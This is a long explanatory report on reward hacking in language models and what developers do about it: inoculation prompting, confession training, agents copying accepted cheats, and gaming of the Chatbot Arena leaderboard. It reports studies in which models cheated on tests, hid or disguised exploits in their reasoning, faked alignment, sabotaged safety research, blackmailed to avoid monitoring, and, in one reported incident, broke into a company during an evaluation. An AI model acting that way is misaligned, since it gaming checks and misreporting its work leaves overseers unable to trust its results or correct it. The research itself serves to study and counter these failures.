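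The model might have been trying to flatter when it wrote that one answer, but the 600-fold increase doesn't depend on that intent. A program that strung words together at random would produce the same effect given enough draws. A rule against deliberate exploits would therefore miss cases in which the effect comes entirely from the developer's selection.

Reinforcement learning also begins by rewarding outputs that the policy happens to produce. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that the models could either solve or get round by editing the puzzle or its test file. The team first trained some of the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. The team had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating.

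One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After training on o4-mini's solutions and then reinforcement learning, it cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. It had copied o4-mini's method, which it could do without sharing any motive o4-mini may have had. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a loophole is enough for reward hacking, even without a hidden agenda.

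### Why permission can matter anyway

Unlike best-of-n, training changes the model, and what the model learns from an exploit can depend on whether the instructions allowed the exploit. If the prompt forbids bypassing the tests, rewarding a program that bypasses them reinforces disobedience as well as the bypass. If the prompt allows the bypass, the same rewarded program is an example of following instructions.

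Inoculation prompting makes use of this difference. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that requests or allows the unwanted behaviour, and removes the prompt before deployment. In the supervised version, which Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, describe, the training loss for each example is:

−log p(answer given system prompt and request)

Minimising this makes the exploit more likely when the prompt is present. It doesn't specify what the model should do when the prompt is absent, and the method relies on the model associating the exploit with the prompt. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises an early result from October 2025, in which a model trained on demonstrations of test cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts requested cheating.

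In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested the idea in reinforcement learning. The team came from Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere, according to CyberScoop. They trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by passing the tests without solving the problem, and it learnt to do so.

The model then misbehaved in ways training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* adds that it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Reinforcement learning from human feedback only partly fixed this. Afterwards, the model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming.

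When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in training but did not develop wider misconduct. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that, of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, this was the most reliable at preventing the wider misconduct. Strict prompts against cheating had the opposite effect, according to the headline in The Decoder, presumably because the cheating still earned reward and now also broke an explicit rule.

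Jose and Stastny independently reproduced the main result. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a system prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. By the end, the models that learnt to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 that averaged ten components, including how often the model used blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct.

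Five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learnt to cheat. Both sets of runs cheated, so judging them only by the exploit would have missed this difference.

The permission in these experiments is unusual because the developer allows something that nobody wants. The permission is a precaution for exploits that the developer can't block, and it doesn't make them legitimate if the standard is what the designer intended.

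### How far the protection extends

Inoculation also worked in *Countdown-Code*, and the model almost never used the loophole once the instruction was gone, though it had done so in training. However, the share of puzzles it really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered. Two other remedies preserved more of the model's ability. Deducting reward for detected cheating let real performance keep improving, and removing the cheating solutions before training gave the best result, with about 78% of puzzles solved.

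Prompts that prohibited editing the tests suppressed cheating quickly, but the stricter version reduced correct solutions to zero. Penalties and filtering are therefore better where a developer can easily identify the exploit. In these puzzles, cheating always involves changing a file, so comparing files detects it.

Telling a model before the training starts that cheating is acceptable doesn't have the same effect. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this, since it defended the view in debates, applied it to related questions and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than every run without the documents.

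Some of that gap existed before the model learnt to cheat, mostly in the blackmail test, but the result held when the researchers left that test out. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. In a control experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the resulting models express those views. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested it on a single model with one main set of documents.

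The inoculation prompt itself is another weakness, because it is ordinary English and a user can type it. Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token, a unit of text that the model treats as one symbol. They trained the token to represent the unwanted behaviour, used it as the system prompt during training and then deleted it, so that no typed text could produce it. These are some of their results for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters:

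| Training | Stores test answers, ordinary prompts | Stores test answers, user types the English prompt | Affirms a user's wrong answer, ordinary prompts | Affirms a user's wrong answer, user types the English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96% | 96% | 30% | 73% |
| English prompt | 5% | 76% | 18% | 50% |
| New token | 4% | 30% | 27% | 62% |

The English prompt nearly eliminated stored answers in normal use, but typing it or a similar prompt brought most of them back. With the new token, typing the prompt produced about as many stored answers as it did in the original model (32%). The token made little difference to sycophancy. On a different task, it made another model keep a desirable trait from the same training data less often.

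Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could recover part of the behaviour in two of the three models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally, in its subtitle, that common remedies can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context.

If inoculation mostly attaches behaviour to a prompt, the prompt's meaning may matter less than the word "permission" implies. Africa and Holmes review earlier findings on this, which are mixed. Tan and colleagues found that meaningless prompts were not very effective, so meaning seems to help. But Riché and Warncke attributed part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt in training. Dubiński and colleagues also found that sentences resembling the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

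The benefit of inoculation in reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Wong and colleagues found that it only partly protected against reward hacking, and Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has nevertheless used it on production models, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup against the spread of misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview.

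### What carries over to learned reward models

In all the reinforcement learning experiments on inoculation described here, the reward came from running tests, not from a learned reward model. A developer can describe a test exploit in one sentence, so it is easy to allow in a prompt. Exploits of a reward model are harder to list in advance, and a developer can't write a prompt that allows an exploit nobody has noticed.

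Many of these exploits also break no instruction. If a reward model scores bullet points too highly, a policy that uses more of them hasn't disobeyed anyone. Permission would then change little about what the policy learns, and there is less reason to expect the habit to spread to sabotage. The results seem more relevant to invented facts and flattery, which developers commonly tell models to avoid. But the new token failed on sycophancy, and the English prompt reduced sycophancy in Qwen but not in OLMo (14.9% without inoculation and 14.7% with it).

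A related method has had some success with a reward that imitates a suggestible rater. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had a model judge users' answers to one-digit additions. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If those values were equally likely, agreeing earned 1 point on average, so a model that didn't know s could expect the same reward for agreeing as for correcting the user.

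Harris and colleagues put a description of the rater's suggestibility in each training prompt. The model could then learn that strict raters reward correcting the user and suggestible raters reward agreeing. At deployment, they told it that the rater wasn't suggestible at all. It wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions.

The average combines six runs that worked well with three that stayed sycophantic. The developers also knew exactly how suggestible their simulated rater was each time. With human raters, they would have to estimate this, and they would need feedback from raters who differ in how easily they are swayed.

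### Reasoning and answers as evidence of an aim

Investigators who want to know what a model was aiming at often start with its written reasoning. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports on a study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, in which 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business. They were told to maximise profit for a year, but not whether to follow rules. Some invented company policies to refuse refunds, and others agreed with competitors to fix prices.

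Soltes says the agents did this deliberately to maximise profitability. Their messages and reasoning logs are good evidence that they weren't making random mistakes. The same records are weaker evidence about whether the models have aims of their own, because maximising profit was the task the researchers had set.

A model's reasoning can also be misleading. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes models trained on coding tasks under five prompts, which ranged from requesting exploits to prohibiting them. Prompts that prohibited exploits delayed and reduced them but did not stop them, and under those prompts the models often hid or disguised the exploits in their reasoning. One model correctly identified the exploits as reward hacking but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

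Training can produce misleading reasoning even without a penalty that teaches concealment. Anthropic also reports that reasoning models don't always describe their reasoning accurately. A written plan to cheat is therefore useful evidence that a model intended to cheat, but the absence of a plan is weak evidence that it didn't.

Asking the model afterwards can establish what it did. AE Studio, a software company, told coding agents to guard a secret token while they repaired a program. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that when the researchers asked directly, the agents admitted all 43 cases in which they had given the token away, and 109 of the 117 in which they had run an untrusted script. The researchers could check these admissions against a log, but they could not use a log to confirm an agent's explanation of why it acted. Jose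 and Stastny's result is a reason to be cautious about such explanations, because their model's stated approval of reward hacking did not predict how it behaved after learning to cheat.

### Changing one condition at a time

Experiments can test a suspected motive more directly, by changing one thing in the model's situation and measuring what happens. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this with coding agents that had to pass a faulty test, which correct programs failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test. Agents could also see a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

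| Change | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows an accepted cheat instead of only honest work | 4% | 94% |
| The instructions add that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with an empty record | 6% | 44% |
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance of a cheat | 96% | 68% |

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. Vaid treats the experiments as better evidence than these statements, because changing only a cheat's label changed how many agents copied it. Activations in a small Llama model also suggested that the label mattered. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the confidence intervals overlap.

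Apparent permission can't fully explain the copying, since 68% of agents still copied a cheat after the audit reversed its acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Agents could also see in the record a method that worked, when no honest attempt could. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

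These agents' weights never changed, so the results concern behaviour in use rather than learning. Inoculation relies on a developer's explicit permission, whereas Vaid's agents had an explicit prohibition and a record suggesting that nobody enforced it. An enforcer can read the prohibition and the record more easily than a model's motives, but any rule based on permission has to specify which one counts. If passing an automated check counted as permission, each exploit that passed would authorise the next.

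The most prominent attempt to establish a motive followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, independently investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR inferred this from text, and a model's written reasoning has the same weaknesses as evidence here as in other cases. Learning how the scorer worked could also have helped the agents score higher, so the two motives are not fully separate.

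Training may also explain the behaviour. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says OpenAI revealed in its technical report that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat. This is compatible with METR's account, since training can produce a motive as well as a habit. The agents lacked permission to break in whatever their motive, so motive matters less for judging the act than for deciding what to change in the training.

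## Asking a model to disclose its own exploits

When AE Studio's researchers asked their coding agents directly, the agents admitted nearly everything they had done wrong. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, because an answer that points out its own flaws usually scores lower than one that hides them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission separately:

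1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward covers correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance and safety.
2. A system message then asks for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer.
3. The report lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. Another reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the report, and nothing in the report can lower the reward for the answer.

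A policy that admits to cheating therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of their crimes.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it marked the sentence-length requirement as not met.

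### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, using relatively little computation and data, then tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, fabrication and disobedience. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure appears to be a share of all test answers, not of violations. If half the answers contained a violation, 8.8% of violations would have gone unreported, but if only a tenth did, the share would be 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a more direct measure, reporting that the model confessed to at least half of its violations in 11 of 12 evaluations.

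The researchers have since acknowledged that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well even before this training, and they found no deliberate omissions among its early errors. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a model that starts out hiding its exploits.

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it more often reported a failed objective and less often said it was unsure. The confessions appeared to get worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learnt that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit.

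In another experiment, a weaker model judged both the answers and the confessions on word-count tasks like the chef's letter. This judge counted badly, and the policy learnt to fool it with false labels. As training went on, the judge became less accurate about the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the policy admitted nearly every failure. Confessions were also mostly accurate when the policy had complied, so it wasn't just confessing to failure every time.

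A small independent replication found the same trend with Qwen3-8B over 100 training steps. However, its prompt told the model to print a word count after each sentence, which practically invited the exploit. A program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the replication didn't test a learned judge of honesty. Confessions stayed honest under system prompts that pressured the model to look compliant, but an explicit order to claim full compliance cut the share of honest confessions to about 3%.

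### Disclosure in the model's reasoning

Developers can also look for exploits in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the reasoning, the confession or both. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with reasoning, though adding confessions sometimes helped. Many of these tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions aren't designed to report. Confessions work even when a model writes no reasoning, but they cover only what the developer asks about.

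Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to disclose in its reasoning when it used an exploit. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. For two of seven cues, they had another model edit Llama's reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, then trained Llama on the edited reasoning. They then ran reinforcement learning with a faulty reward function that gave credit for the wrong answer whenever a cue was present.

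All the models learnt to follow the cues more than 99% of the time. The share of undisclosed exploits is (1 − admission rate) × rate of following the cue, so it depended almost entirely on how often each model admitted the influence. These are averages for the five cues that Turpin and colleagues had left out of the first stage:

| Training before reinforcement learning | Admission rate before reinforcement learning | Admission rate after | Undisclosed exploits after, as a share of all answers |
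|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To admit the influence of cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The model received the same reward whether or not it mentioned the cue. After the model was trained to ignore cues, reinforcement learning brought the exploit back, and the model's reasoning mentioned it even less than before.

The 94% admission rate overstates how informative the admissions were. Late in training, the model trained to admit cues did so almost every time, including when the cue hadn't changed its answer. Its balanced accuracy at distinguishing answers the cue had changed from those it hadn't peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%, where 50% is chance. An admission at that stage was evidence that the reward was faulty, but offered little evidence about whether the cue had changed that particular answer. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder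 tasks, encouraging a model to reason about exploits could help it discover new ones.

### What newer models report

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether recent models disclose exploits without special training. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. The instructions were to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts:

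| Model | Attempts with cheating, out of 120 | Cheating clearly explained | Cheating at least partly disclosed | Conflict recognised but not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 60% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 59% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 14% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 100% | 0% |

The models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts, so ignorance explains little of their failure to disclose. Many partial disclosures were evasive. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, called a deliberately wrong temperature conversion a "compatibility value". Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts and relied on two AI judges, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated equally often and disclosed it very differently, so a model's honesty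 about exploits can't be inferred from how often it uses them.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts, found that in 42.7% of 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy.

### When disclosure pays

Suppose that an exploit earns G points and an honest attempt earns H. Admitting the exploit costs P points. If the policy conceals it, an audit catches it with probability q and imposes a fine F. The average rewards are:

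exploit and admit: G − P

exploit and conceal: G − qF

honest attempt: H

Admitting pays better than concealing only when P < qF. The exploit's reward, G, appears on both sides and cancels, so this condition doesn't determine whether exploiting pays in the first place. With invented values of 5 for G, 2 for H and 20 for F, the results are:

| Cost of admitting (P) | Chance of being caught (q) | Exploit and admit | Exploit and conceal | Honest attempt | Best-paid behaviour |
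|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 | 4 | 2 | Exploit and admit |
| 3.5 | 5% | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | Exploit and conceal |
| 0 | 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 | Exploit and admit |
| 3.5 | 20% | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Honest attempt |

With a full amnesty (P = 0), the policy reports its exploits, but each one still earns 3 points more than an honest attempt. Punishing admissions when audits are rare stops the reports but not the exploits. An amnesty can even undo a deterrent that works. With a 20% chance of being caught, a policy that couldn't confess would do best to make an honest attempt. If confessing spares it the penalty, it earns more by exploiting and then confessing.

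P has to lie between G − H and qF, here between 3 and 4, to encourage both honest attempts and the admission of any exploit that still occurs. If audits are too rare or fines too small for qF to exceed G − H, no value of P makes the honest attempt the most rewarding option. Alternatively, developers can fine exploits found in audits whether or not the policy admitted them. Admitting an exploit then does not change the fine, and a separate reward for honesty can make admitting it the better option.

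OpenAI's method sets P at zero, and the company acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. Developers will be tempted to penalise whatever the model confesses. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confessions could then lose their effectiveness, because penalising them favours dishonest models as well as honest, harmless ones. Turpin and colleagues suggest using admissions to find and repair errors in the reward before retraining, or to reject individual answers once the model is in use, neither of which penalises the model during training for making an admission.

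Developers can also make the honest option more attractive. In Ozer and Nti's original tasks, following the specification meant leaving a test failing, so the task would not be accepted. They then told the agents that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating fell to zero in 280 attempts across all seven models, and the agents reported the conflict in 279. In the terms used above, the new instruction raised H. But no reward or fine depended on the agents' choices, so clearer instructions may account for the whole effect.

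### Whether a policy can fool the judge of honesty

The reward for a confession also comes from a learned judge, which a policy might exploit like any other reward model. Barak and colleagues accept that the judge can be fooled, but argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to get its reward. In their example, a policy can solve a programming task 10% of the time, while an attempt to trick the reward model works 50% of the time, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Suppose a false denial would also fool the honesty judge 50% of the time. An honest confession still gets more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time, which should be easy when the policy can point to the line of code it used to cheat.

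*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a similar comparison largely predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning. A model could either support an honest verdict with evidence that a checker verified, or give another verdict that nobody checked. Apart from an effect that faded during training, honesty grew when the reward for verified evidence, multiplied by the model's success rate at producing it, exceeded the reward for the unchecked verdict. For example, if verified evidence earns 1 point and the unchecked verdict earns 0.4, the model has to produce verified evidence more than 40% of the time for honesty to grow. Some runs that started slightly below the threshold still became honest, because the checks helped the model improve at producing evidence.

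Barak and colleagues' argument is convincing for admissions but weaker for denials. A judge can check the claim "I stored the answer to the third test" by looking at one part of the program. It has to search for every possible violation to check "I followed every instruction", which is about as hard as judging the original answer. If the judge accepts 90% of honest admissions but misses a well-hidden exploit 95% of the time, denying the exploit earns a higher reward on average. The experiment with the weak judge is only partly reassuring, because a wrong word count is easy to verify once the policy has disclosed it, and lying about it gained the policy little. The tangled programs from Wen and colleagues' study would be a harder test.

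Some admissions are also false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with none of the hidden behaviours under study still gave a specific, incriminating confession. Confession rates for the other models varied greatly with the wording of the question. A judge that rewards plausible admissions could encourage models to invent them.

### Exploits that the model doesn't recognise

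A policy can't honestly report an exploit it is unaware of. OpenAI found that when confessions failed, the model was usually confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. In the replication with Qwen3-8B, making the model number every word before confessing removed most of the errors. This kind of check helps when the model can compare its work against a clear requirement.

Padding is a more difficult case. Suppose a reward model slightly favours long answers, and the policy's answers double in length during training. No single answer breaks an instruction, and the policy sees only its own text, not the score each extra paragraph earned. An honest confession could therefore report full compliance. Training against deception wouldn't necessarily help either. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, had their best results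 with general anti-deception training and prompts that encourage honesty, but they define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, which an honest confession is not.

A model may be able to disclose more about its training than it normally does. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented reward model biases and never disclose doing so. When asked to review its own answers, it disclosed none of the exploits. Dietz and colleagues then trained an extra set of weights, switched on only after the model had answered, to review the answer honestly. With these weights, the model flagged 96.6% of the exploitative answers and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. The original Llama model, which had never learnt the biases, flagged only 46.1% of the exploitative answers. Some reviews named the specific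 bias, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population.

This shows that a model can hold information about an exploit that it doesn't reveal when asked ordinary questions. But the researchers had deliberately taught this model the biases. A policy that drifted towards longer answers through thousands of small differences in reward may never have learnt a description of what it was doing.

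Padding is also a habit that shows up only across many answers, and models seem to be poor at predicting their own habits. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read descriptions of situations and predicted how they would behave. The correlation between direct predictions and actual behaviour averaged only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Confessions avoid part of this problem because the model can reread the answer it is reporting on, but one long answer doesn't show that the others have grown longer too. Developers could add "no padding" to the instructions that the confession must cover, but by then they would already suspect the exploit and could measure the length of the answers themselves.

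## Rules for developers who optimise for preference leaderboards

A developer usually knows what it did to raise a model's score. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes determine each chatbot's rank, the techniques are mostly ordinary product development. A company builds several versions of a model and releases the one people like best, trains on feedback from users, and makes the answers easier to read. These techniques can improve a chatbot, but they can also raise its rank without making it better.

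### Picking the best of several variants

If a developer submits 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level, purely by luck. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes per variant, close to the site's minimum of 1,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Average bonus for the highest score |
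|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few variants bring most of the bonus, so a limit of three would still leave 8 points of it. Collecting new votes is a better remedy. If the site keeps the winner's 1,200 early votes and adds 3,600 new ones, the 20-point bonus shrinks to 5. If it counts only the new votes, the bonus disappears.

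Real variants also differ in their true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured score will be about 28 points above the average variant's true score. Half of that lead is luck. The other half is real and would remain however many new votes were collected, but a variant can win votes by flattering people as well as by being right.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

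In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage. They combined data on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find out who was testing anonymous models. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. They attributed 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories.

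Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* in the NeurIPS conference listing attributes the 27 variants only to "one provider". But the site's operator, then called LMArena, disputed other claims but not the count. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, LMArena said it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as it had many other developers. By its own count, it had run more than 300 such tests by April 2025.

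Singh and colleagues couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. If these are 95% intervals, a gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the overlap doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who releases only the higher-scoring copy benefits from such chance differences.

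Estimates differ on how much a developer gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and report about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another. LMArena replies that their simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation behind the table above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is plausible as the gain from luck alone. That figure excludes the gain from real differences between variants, which LMArena regards as improvement.

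Singh and colleagues also found that access to the site's data was unequal. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, whereas no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Testing more variants also brings in more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

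LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as open. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and the figure in the revised paper rises to 38.6% when open-weight models are included. LMArena also says that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. It published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, but it remains disputed whether smaller developers knew they could test many variants at once.

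To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, with the same total amount of training. Going from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena says ArenaHard isn't representative of the live site.

Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with the site's ranking, but such a correlation can break down once developers train for the test. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data help a model win on Arena-like prompts when an AI judges the answers. It does not show how many human votes the data would add.

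These disputes stem from a disagreement about the purpose of the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues want it to measure general quality, so they treat a gain that appears only on Arena-like prompts as overfitting. LMArena wants it to measure what people prefer, and in a statement quoted by The Decoder says it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers optimise for millions of people's preferences.

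### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes statements about it from Meta and LMArena on his blog. In the launch announcement, Meta said that Maverick, one of the new models, offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place on LMArena's leaderboard.

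Meta submitted a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena from the one people could download. In its announcement, Meta disclosed this with the word "experimental". According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta acknowledged the difference in fine print, which researchers found in the company's documentation. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users had assumed the versions were the same until they noticed that the public one lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in battles. The newsletter Interconnects' *Llama 4* criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

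LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the battles and adding the public version to the site. It said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the public version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The often-repeated figure of 32nd place comes from a user's social media post quoted in the article.

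LMArena later wrote, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick was not publicly available, so either the rule was unclear or nobody had enforced it.

LMArena promised to update its rules, but those it published on 8 September (LMArena, 2025) did not include the requirement that would have caught this case, which is that the tested model must match the released one. By 30 April 2026, the company, now called Arena, required developers who wanted a score listed before a model's release to confirm in writing that the two would match. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

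### Removing the effect of style

The operator can also change the ranking so that certain techniques bring less benefit. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms for length and formatting to the usual formula:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(s(a) − s(b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, such as their length or their number of headers, bold phrases or lists. It is the difference between the two values divided by their sum, then rescaled. For length, the ratio before rescaling is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates the γ values and the chatbots' scores together from the votes, so a chatbot gets less credit for a win that can be attributed to its longer answer.

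Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, an answer that is longer by that amount wins 56% of the time against an equally good opponent. A chatbot whose answers were always that much longer would gain 43 points. Some ranks changed considerably:

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
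|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The regression can adjust only for the features that someone has listed, so a developer can always look for one it doesn't yet include. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth, The Decoder reported, still far above the public version. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also controlled for emoji and tone, and the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank while Claude 3.7 rose.

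Style control can also remove credit for real quality. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, and the regression may attribute the resulting votes to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. It also acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Some visitors may want a friendly answer, and a ranking that controls for tone leaves out that preference.

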